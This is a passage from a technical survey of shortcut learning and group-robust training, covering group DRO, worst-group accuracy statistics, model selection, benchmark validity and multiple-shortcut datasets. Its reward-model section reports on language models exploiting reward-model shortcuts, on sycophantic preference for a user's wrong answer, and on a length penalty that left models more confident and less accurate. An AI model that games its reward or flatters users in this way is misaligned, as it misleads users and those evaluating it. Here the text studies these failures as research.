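Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, combined group DRO with preference pairs. Let $D_g$ be the pairs from group $g$. The objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{g}\; L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; D_g)$$

and the algorithm raises the weights of groups with high losses much as Sagawa and colleagues' does. The convergence proof again requires a convex loss.

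The main experiment used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the most common answer in a country counted as the better response, and a random other answer counted as the worse one. Gemma-2B was fine-tuned with a variant of the method that uses a squared loss instead of the DPO loss. Compared with the same training without group weights, the worst group had lower loss and higher accuracy, and the losses of the five groups were more similar.

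The algorithm gave extra weight to two groups where the model had been weak from the start. If the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China. Weights based on group size would then have favoured the wrong countries. Ramesh and colleagues also note that the method offers no real advantage when the groups are equal in size and equally hard.

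This experiment doesn't involve a shortcut, because each country's answers are correct for that country and the prompt names the country so that the model can answer accordingly. The same objective could be applied to pairs grouped by whether the better response is longer or shorter, but the prompt would have to leave out the group, since telling the model that the shorter response is better would reveal the answer.

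### Length and style in reward models

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it on preference pairs, then use reinforcement learning to make a language model write responses that score highly. This process also rewards the language model for exploiting any shortcut in the reward model.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a long correct answer. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

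The researchers then projected out a length direction, estimated as the average difference between the representations of long and short correct answers to the same questions. This holds correctness fixed, just as comparing backgrounds within one bird type holds bird type fixed. To test the filter, they had each reward model choose the best of 64 responses to new prompts. For mathematics, the absolute correlation between length and reward among responses to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

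The same approach failed for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise judged correctly. Projecting out a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

#### When the penalty moves the problem

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, went a step further and trained language models against a corrected reward. This is the most informative design among these reward-model studies because it measures what the trained model does, including behaviour that the correction did not target. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

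$$\tilde R = R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds per setting. They used group relative policy optimisation, which is unrelated to Ramesh and colleagues' method, also abbreviated GRPO.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
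| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. The penalty did not affect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a team that checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered it a success.

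Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that length and caution go together. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" take up tokens, and reward models already score them lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with such a phrase. A length penalty discourages these phrases further. Some of the accuracy lost under the penalty may have a simpler cause, since a shorter answer leaves less room to work out a fact before stating it.

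Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. They construct four starting models that share the same reward, correction and fixed set of responses, so every score is identical. Training still succeeds in one case and does harm in another, because it moves each model towards responses that the fixed set represents poorly.

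One published length correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled responses to all prompts. But a reward model is used to compare responses to the same prompt, and within prompts, the four newer reward models ended up giving higher rewards to shorter responses. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction. None of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved. Showing this would require measuring the quality of responses the model writes after training, along with other likely shortcuts in them, such as confidence and sycophancy.

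### Which results test a different shift

Several of these results concern only the shortcut the researchers built into the training data. Shuieh and colleagues varied how common it was, and Moya and colleagues reversed its direction in the test. Ramesh and colleagues tested on the same countries and survey as in training. The recommender tests used purchases made after those in the training data, so they include some change over time, but the prompt format stayed the same.

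Lamparth and colleagues tested beyond the targeted shortcut by measuring confidence and accuracy under a length penalty. Fein and colleagues took the length direction found in mathematics answers and filtered it out on RewardBench2, a benchmark of general prompts. The filter carried over with little loss of accuracy. In the older reward model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

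Nam and Demszky trained only on statements about a teacher's experience and then tested on other kinds of irrelevant information. The table shows how sensitive the instructional-support ratings were before and after Debiasing-DPO. A sensitivity of zero is ideal.

| Model | Teacher's education | Teacher's certification | Teacher's race and gender | User's own rating | User is the teacher, or a coach |
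|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 1.17 → 0.39 | 0.66 → 0.28 | −0.47 → −0.07 | 1.22 → 0.92 | −0.06 → 0.19 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.94 → 0.16 | 0.46 → 0.01 | −0.11 → −0.24 | 3.22 → 3.83 | 0.66 → 0.31 |
| Llama 3B | 0.94 → 0.12 | 0.43 → 0.16 | −0.46 → −0.01 | 0.22 → 0.38 | 0.09 → 0.19 |
| Llama 8B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.32 → −0.17 | −0.11 → 0.04 | 1.32 → 0.50 | 0.06 → 0.62 |

The training carried over well to education and certification, which also suggest how competent the teacher is. It carried over to race and gender in three of the four models. For the two kinds of information about the user, which were used to test for sycophancy, sensitivity increased in five of eight cases. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost stopped responding to the teacher's experience, but its rating still moved by 3.8 points on a 7-point scale when the user stated a rating first.

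## Choosing a method and a checkpoint from worst-group results

People usually choose among defences, settings and checkpoints by worst-group accuracy, and this score often comes from very few examples. If a group has $n$ examples and the model's true accuracy on such examples is $p$, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 4.8 percentage points for an accuracy of 85% on 56 examples, the size of the smallest Waterbirds training group. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so a measured 85% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 75% to 95%.

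| Examples in the group | Standard error at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25.2 points |
| 56 | 4.8 |
| 133 (waterbirds on land, validation set) | 3.1 |
| about 640 (waterbirds on land, test set) | 1.4 |

Many published gaps between methods are smaller than these errors. Park and colleagues report that their method beat the next best by 0.9 points on Waterbirds, 0.8 on MultiNLI and 0.3 on CivilComments. Their Waterbirds score is 91.2% ± 0.2, but such a range normally describes variation between training runs on the same test images. At that accuracy, having only about 640 images gives a sampling error of 1.1 points, which further training runs don't reduce.

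If two models are tested on the same images, it is better to compare them on the images where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 40 of 640 images, and the first model is right on 23 of these and the second on 17. The first model leads by 0.9 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is roughly $\sqrt{40}/640$, or 1.0 percentage point, so the lead could easily be chance.

The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a model classifies both images in a group of two correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, although a model with a true accuracy of 50% would do this a quarter of the time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that this problem can make a standard test detect differences between subgroups that don't exist, and proposes a Bayesian test for small samples. For a single group with two correct answers out of two, a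 simple Bayesian calculation that initially treats every true accuracy as equally likely gives a 95% interval from 29% to 99%.

### The lowest of several noisy scores

Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of several noisy measurements, which biases it downwards. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% in every group and each group has 56 test examples. Some groups will score below 85% by chance, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these scores. Its expected value is about 80% with four groups and 77% with sixteen.

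The bias in worst-group accuracy is small when one group is far worse than the rest, because that group then has the lowest score almost every time. The bias is largest when the groups have similar accuracies, as they do after a successful defence. Comparisons between methods are therefore fairest when they use the same groups, and a worst-group score over 16 groups is not comparable with one over four.

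Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, studied image datasets with up to 400 combinations of subject and artistic style. They propose selecting models by the average accuracy of the $M$ worst groups instead of the accuracy of the single worst group. When there were many groups, this led to models with better final worst-group accuracy.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation score biases that score upward. If 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 85% on a group with 56 validation images and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 94% on those images. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. The final estimate has to come from images that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

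When data are scarce, worst-group results may be too noisy to use for selection. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) advise in *Shaky Prepend* that overall loss is then often more reliable, and that people with plenty of data should tune on the measure they care about. But if the validation data contain the same shortcut correlation as the training data, selecting on overall loss favours models that use the shortcut. The average of the group accuracies is a reasonable compromise, because it uses more examples than the worst group's accuracy and still gives each group equal weight.

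### Selecting a model without group labels

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose hyperparameters and stopping points. Just Train Twice (JTT) does this, and *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes that SELF, which retrains the last layer on examples where two models disagree, does too. Gourabathina and colleagues mark this use of labels with a separate symbol in their results, which makes the methods easier to compare.

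The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method. For the method in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), worst-group accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars on different backgrounds. The method selects its settings using inferred groups instead of annotated ones.

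The broadest test of selection without group labels is SubpopBench, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Change is Hard*. They compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. Each method got 16 random combinations of settings, and the researchers reran the best one with three random seeds. In the hardest condition, neither the training data nor the validation data had group labels. Methods that normally work with groups used the classes instead, and the researchers selected models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever class the model handles worst. These are some of the worst-group accuracies:

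| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 59.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% | 60.1% |
| Upsampling, by class | 70.0% | 74.1% | 61.0% | 66.8% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO, by class | 73.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% | 64.1% | 64.5% |
| Classifier retraining (CRT) | 76.3% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 66.1% |
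| Deep feature reweighting (DFR), by class | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 66.2% |

JTT lost almost all of its advantage over standard training. CRT and DFR, which retrain only the classifier on balanced data, had the highest averages of the six methods. But much of the improvement came from one dataset, the CheXpert X-rays, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. That increase makes up 60% of group DRO's average gain over all 12 datasets. Group DRO was balancing classes on CheXpert, so the increase is mostly a correction for class imbalance.

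Yang and colleagues also trained the features and the classifier separately. Balancing the classifier's training data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by a shortcut and by 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance. Balancing the data used to train the features changed worst-group accuracy by less than half a point on either kind of dataset. This agrees with evidence from last-layer retraining that standard training often learns adequate features.

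#### How much the selection criterion matters

Yang and colleagues then compared criteria for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how much worst-group test accuracy each criterion lost relative to the best possible stopping point:

| Criterion on the validation data | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −0.4 | −3.2 | −1.8 |
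| Highest average of the class accuracies | −4.4 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Smallest gap between classes | −6.1 | −1.9 | −4.1 | −2.7 |
| Highest overall AUC | −12.2 | −10.4 | −8.2 | −8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −13.7 | −15.0 |

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the resulting worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on average across all the methods. Earlier work had found losses of over 20 points when researchers selected by average accuracy. Much of that loss therefore came from the selection criterion rather than from the missing group labels.

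Worst-class accuracy works well on CelebA because the worst group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class. It doesn't reveal a shortcut that predicts both classes equally well. Suppose the classes are the same size and the shortcut agrees with the label in 98% of each. A model that uses only the shortcut scores 98% on both classes, so anyone selecting by worst-class accuracy would choose it over a model that recognises the real task feature 90% of the time.

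A small number of group labels can help in that situation. The method in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) used group labels for 3% to 15% of the validation data, partly to train a predictor of the shortcut and partly for tuning. It outperformed other methods that need few or no group labels. For CelebA, 15% of the validation set is about 3,000 images. If blond men are as rare there as in the training set, only about 27 of these images show blond men, so the tuning score for that group still has a standard error of around 7 points.

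#### Worst-group accuracy and false alarms

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their positive predictions were wrong. For example, among 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, one model might detect 70 of the ill patients and raise 30 false alarms, while another detects 90 and raises 180 false alarms. The second model has higher worst-class accuracy (80% against 70%), but only a third of its alarms are correct, compared with 70% for the first. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a false alarm is, which worst-group accuracy doesn't take into account.

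### When benchmarks disagree

Published benchmark results are an unreliable substitute for testing many methods yourself, because benchmarks often rank the methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found this disagreement when it examined 22 methods on eight standard benchmarks from SubpopBench. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR was best on Waterbirds and second-worst on NICO++.

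That contrast does not hold in the SubpopBench results without any group labels, where DFR had the highest score on both datasets (89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++). A likely reason is that balancing by group leaves DFR with very little data on NICO++, while balancing by class does not. NICO++ has 60 classes and six kinds of surroundings, and some of the resulting 360 groups are tiny or empty.

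The NICO++ scores are also coarse. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%. Averages over three runs take these values if each run scored either 33.3% or 40%, for example 5 or 6 correct out of 15. In that case, one image may be enough to change a method's rank.

#### Three criteria for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three properties that a benchmark needs if it is to measure how well methods deal with shortcuts:

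1. **Standard training fails.** A model trained in the standard way should do much better on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. **The benchmark separates methods.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. **Similar benchmarks agree.** Two benchmarks with a similar shortcut problem should rank methods similarly, and agreement should fall as the problems become less alike.

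The third criterion requires a way to say how similar two problems are. Bell and colleagues use a statistic $K$ for how much harder the shortcut makes the task:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{RW})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{ERM})}$$

Here $X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group, $M_{ERM}$ is a model from standard training, and $M_{RW}$ is the same kind of model trained with upweighting by group. $K$ is high if reweighting makes the correct labels of the worst group much more probable. If $K$ is an average per example, as its size suggests, then a value of 1.32 for Waterbirds means the reweighted model typically gives the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability as the standard model does.

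Simpler measures, such as the mutual information between shortcut and label, reflect only how often the two occur together. $K$ also depends on how easily the model can learn the shortcut and the task. In tests on altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose when the researchers strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

Reweighting can fail for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, such as when a network fits all its training data, and $K$ would then be too low. This is less of a concern because Bell and colleagues got almost identical results when they used group DRO instead.

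The table includes two benchmarks built as checks. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs Plants has a geographical attribute that models can hardly detect, so it contains no usable shortcut. The last column shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, and higher values are better.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
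|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| Animals vs Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
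| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |

ImageNetBG, an object dataset with altered backgrounds, fails all three criteria. MultiNLI and Animals vs Plants fail the third. Group DRO had its clearest lead over simple balancing on MultiNLI, so that lead may reflect something other than resistance to a shortcut. But $K$ depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues used BERT for text and ResNet-50 for images, so MultiNLI can properly be compared with only one other text benchmark. Its failure on the third criterion is therefore weak evidence.

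#### Choosing by the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest computing $K$ for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. They tested this by treating each dataset in turn as the new one, and also on Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from different regions of the world. They compared it with using the method that had the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO, or over the valid ones only, which was upsampling by group.

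| New dataset | Best average, all benchmarks | Best average, valid benchmarks | Best on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Coloured digits | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
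| Average | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

Choosing the method that did best on the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, including a tie on NICO++. Most of these wins were by about a point or less, and this strategy lost almost 8 points on MetaShift. Averaged across the datasets, it did slightly worse than always upsampling by group.

Computing $K$ requires group labels and two trained models. Someone who has these can usually try a few methods on their own data, which is more informative than $K$. The more useful result may be that upsampling, upweighting, group DRO and CRT combined high median accuracy with little variation across benchmarks.

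### When the validation data contain the shortcut too

Most benchmarks have far more minority examples for validation than a real project would. Delzer and Bender tested defences under harsher conditions on five image datasets. Four of these had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. Every minority group had eight training images and two validation images, and the shortcut was equally strong in both sets. In the symmetric version, the shortcut feature agreed with the label in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric version, the feature's two values were equally common in one class, while 98% of images in the other had the same value.

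| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or healthy tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Follicles was small already, so the researchers used it with its natural correlation.

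The starting models had learned the shortcuts thoroughly. On symmetric Camelyon17, standard training reached 99% accuracy on the validation set but only 9.2% on the worst test group. The validation set had 200 images, half from each class, so the model made two errors and its accuracy on each class was at least 98%. Checking worst-class validation accuracy would therefore not have revealed the problem.

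#### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Besides group DRO, DFR and the two ClArC methods, which filter out a direction for the shortcut or penalise sensitivity to it, the comparison included counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). It creates new minority examples from the model's own mistakes:

1. Train an image generator on the biased training data.
2. For each image, use the generator to make small, realistic changes until the biased model changes its prediction. The result is called a counterfactual.
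3. Ask a teacher, such as a human expert, whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the model must have responded to something other than the task feature.
4. Add those images to the training data with their original labels, and fine-tune the model.

For example, the generator might turn the water behind a waterbird into land until the model predicts "landbird". The teacher still labels the image a waterbird, so it becomes a new example of a waterbird on land. This works even if the minority group was empty. CFKD chooses a checkpoint by the share of counterfactuals for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed, so it needs no group labels.

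CFKD needs a good teacher. Delzer and Bender used a model trained on a balanced version of the data, in which the shortcut did not predict the label, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 images, four for each original. Bender co-invented CFKD, so this is not an independent test of it.

#### Results with true group labels

These are the worst-group accuracies when the methods that need group labels had the correct ones:

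| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
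| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Average | 22.3% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 47.9% | 48.4% | 35.8% |

Delzer and Bender select and rank models mainly by the average of the four group accuracies. CFKD was best by that measure on six of the nine datasets and averaged 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC, 75.2% for P-ClArC, 71.3% for group DRO and 68.8% for DFR. It was best by worst-group accuracy on only four, and it lowered worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17. The researchers could not find out why, partly because judging altered tissue images takes expert knowledge. DFR's lead over the other methods on Follicles may be a single test image.

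The design put group DRO and DFR at a disadvantage. Group DRO normally replaces standard training, but here the researchers applied it afterwards, to models that were already biased. Most of these models classified every training image correctly, so there was little loss left for group DRO to reduce. DFR normally uses held-out data, but here it reused 32 training images on most datasets, and in most cases the model already classified all of them correctly. DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the model still misclassified some of them.

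All the networks were small and started from random weights. A pretrained network would probably have better features for the task, which should especially help DFR. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing how to repair a biased model with very little data, but it doesn't show which method is best for fine-tuning in general.

#### Results with inferred group labels

The researchers repeated the comparison with groups inferred by SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. For four of the nine datasets, including both versions of CelebA Blond, it produced no usable groups. Even where it did, a person had to outline the clusters by hand, because automatic clustering almost never worked. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there. The table averages worst-group accuracy over the five remaining datasets:

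| Method | True group labels | Inferred group labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 44.0% | 38.6% |
| Group DRO | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 57.8% | 48.4% |

CFKD averaged 64.1% on these datasets without group labels, and the uncorrected models averaged 22.3%.

Wrong labels explain only part of the difference. On Squares, the inferred labels were almost perfect, but using them raised RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on the symmetric version from 53.6% to 75.2% and lowered P-ClArC's on the asymmetric version from 63.0% to 32.2%. Such large changes with nearly the same labels suggest that chance in model selection can account for much of a result here.

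With two validation images per minority group, the measured accuracy on a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In the symmetric datasets, a model that is right on half of all minority examples has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four minority validation images correctly. If 100 settings each produced a model like this, about six would have perfect minority validation accuracy. The ClArC methods needed large searches, so they were more likely to select a setting that scored well by chance than DFR and group DRO, which had few settings to tune.

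The searches missed better models. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC worked best on test images when it filtered the sixth layer, but its validation score was highest when it filtered the first. On symmetric CelebA Smiling with inferred labels, the model selected for RR-ClArC did poorly, although another of the method's top 20 candidates would have done about as well as the best model with true labels.

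### A selection procedure

1. **Label validation and test groups first.** Collect extra minority examples for both sets, even if this makes them less typical of the training data. At 85% accuracy, a standard error of 2 points takes about 320 examples in the smallest group, and 3 points takes about 140.
2. **Start with a few simple candidates.** Standard training, balancing by group and last-layer retraining take little tuning. Add group DRO if the budget allows, training it from the original pretrained weights. Give each method the same number of trials, and keep that number low if the validation groups are small.
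3. **Match the selection criterion to the data.** Use worst-group accuracy if every validation group has at least a hundred or so examples, and the average of the group accuracies if some have fewer. Without group labels, use worst-class accuracy, but only after checking by hand that the shortcut doesn't serve both classes equally well. Avoid overall accuracy.
4. **Treat small differences as ties.** Rerun the leading candidates with several random seeds and compare them on the same examples. If the gap is within about two standard errors, prefer the method with fewer settings to tune.
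5. **Use the test set once.** Report the accuracy and number of examples for every group, along with precision if false alarms are costly. If the smallest group has only a handful of test examples, collect more before relying on the result.

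## Testing a defence on shifts its groups do not describe

A high worst-group score guarantees little about performance outside the listed groups. Group DRO prepares a model for any change in the proportions of the training groups, but not for changes in what those groups contain. Balancing and last-layer retraining have the same limit.

Suppose that two photo agencies put their logos on the Waterbirds images. One agency's logo is on 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds, the other agency's logo is on the rest, and these shares are the same on land and on water. Nobody has labelled the logos. As in the worked example for last-layer retraining, the bird feature $t$ is right in 90% of images, and the features err independently. Once the four groups have equal weight, the background gets a weight of zero, and the best logistic classifier has the score

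$$2.20\,t + 2.94\,l$$

where $l$ is $+1$ for the first logo and $-1$ for the second. It follows the logo whenever the logo and the bird disagree. A classifier that uses only the bird does worse on every mixture of the groups but far better when the logos are random or swapped:

| Test images | Bird and logo | Bird only |
|---|---|---|
| Any mixture of the four groups | 95% | 90% |
| No logos | 90% | 90% |
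| Logos assigned at random | 50% | 90% |
| Logos swapped | 5% | 90% |

Selecting by worst-group accuracy would favour the first classifier. Group DRO can't correct that classifier either, because the loss is the same in all four groups and no choice of group weights changes how often the logo predicts the correct label.

The training data alone can't determine which feature to trust. Alavi (2026) points out in *Peel, Don't Whack* that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature will stay reliable. As with missing minority groups, the information has to come from outside the training data.

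### Several shortcuts at once

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, to see what happens when a defence targets only one. Each image shows a car on a background with an object beside it, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (e.g. an alley or a forest road) matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object (e.g. a fire hydrant or a cow). The two vary independently, so neither matches the car in only 0.25% of images, which is 20 of the 8,000 training images reported in the paper's supplement.

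The researchers trained each method with labels for one shortcut or for both. The last three columns show how far accuracy changes, in points, when the background, the object or both are wrong:

| Shortcut labels | Method | Usual accuracy | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard training | 97.8% | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
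| | Subsetting by group | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Object | Group DRO | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| | Subsetting by group | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | Group DRO | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| | Subsetting by group | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| | Domain-independent learning | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

Group DRO with background labels made the model much less dependent on backgrounds, but more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by a wrong object. A team that had labelled only backgrounds would probably have called this a success. If objects in its validation data still matched the car 95% of the time, the team would have seen accuracy on cars with the wrong background rise from about 81% to 89%.

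Using labels for both shortcuts removed most of the problem, but subsetting to eight equal groups leaves about 80 training images, which explains why the usual accuracy was only 71.1%. The test set is also small. Each drop depends on about 125 of its 500 images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the increase from 11.3 to 26.9 points is too large to be explained that way.

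#### Why suppressing one shortcut can expose another

The logo example shows the mechanism. Before balancing, the classifier also gives the background a weight of 2.94. These are its scores for a clearly visible waterbird, where a positive score is correct:

| Waterbird image | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Background and logo both right | 8.09 | 5.14 |
| Background wrong | 2.20 | 5.14 |
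| Logo wrong | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Both wrong | −3.69 | −0.75 |

The weight on the logo is the same as before, but a correct background no longer helps the bird's features outweigh a wrong logo.

Alavi proves a general version for linear models. Each feature has a strength, which in the logistic case is the log-odds that it is right. The margin of an image is the strength of the task feature, plus the strengths of the shortcuts that are right, minus those of the wrong ones. Removing a shortcut of strength $s$ turns a group from correct to incorrect exactly when the shortcut was right in that group and the margin was between 0 and $s$. Removing a shortcut can only raise the lowest margin over all combinations of right and wrong shortcuts, which here rises from −3.69 to −0.75. This fits the UrbanCars table, where every defence that used shortcut labels reduced the drop for images with both cues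 wrong, even when it made another column worse.

Under this rule, a defence can stop removing shortcuts once the task feature is stronger than all the remaining ones together, because the model then classifies every combination correctly.

Alavi tested this on Waterbirds images with an added watermark that agreed with the label 90% of the time. Training with randomly swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with swapped backgrounds, to 85.8% with randomised watermarks, and to 98.2% with both. The harm to single groups was much smaller than on UrbanCars, probably because a pretrained network recognises birds well enough to rely little on either shortcut.

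*MiMu* (2025), which presents a defence against several shortcuts in transformers, described the interactions between shortcuts as unknown. Alavi's experiments suggest that their effects are often close to additive. In a network trained from scratch with four shortcuts, the sum of the effects of single changes predicted accuracy under combined changes almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$).

#### Defences that infer the shortcut

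JTT and similar methods have the same problem, because a network learns different shortcuts at different times. After one pass through UrbanCars, a standard model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The length of the first training run determined which shortcut JTT suppressed. When Li and colleagues collected JTT's error set after one pass, the accuracy drop for a wrong background shrank to 8.1 points and the drop for a wrong object grew to 13.3. When they collected it after two passes, the drops were 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object.

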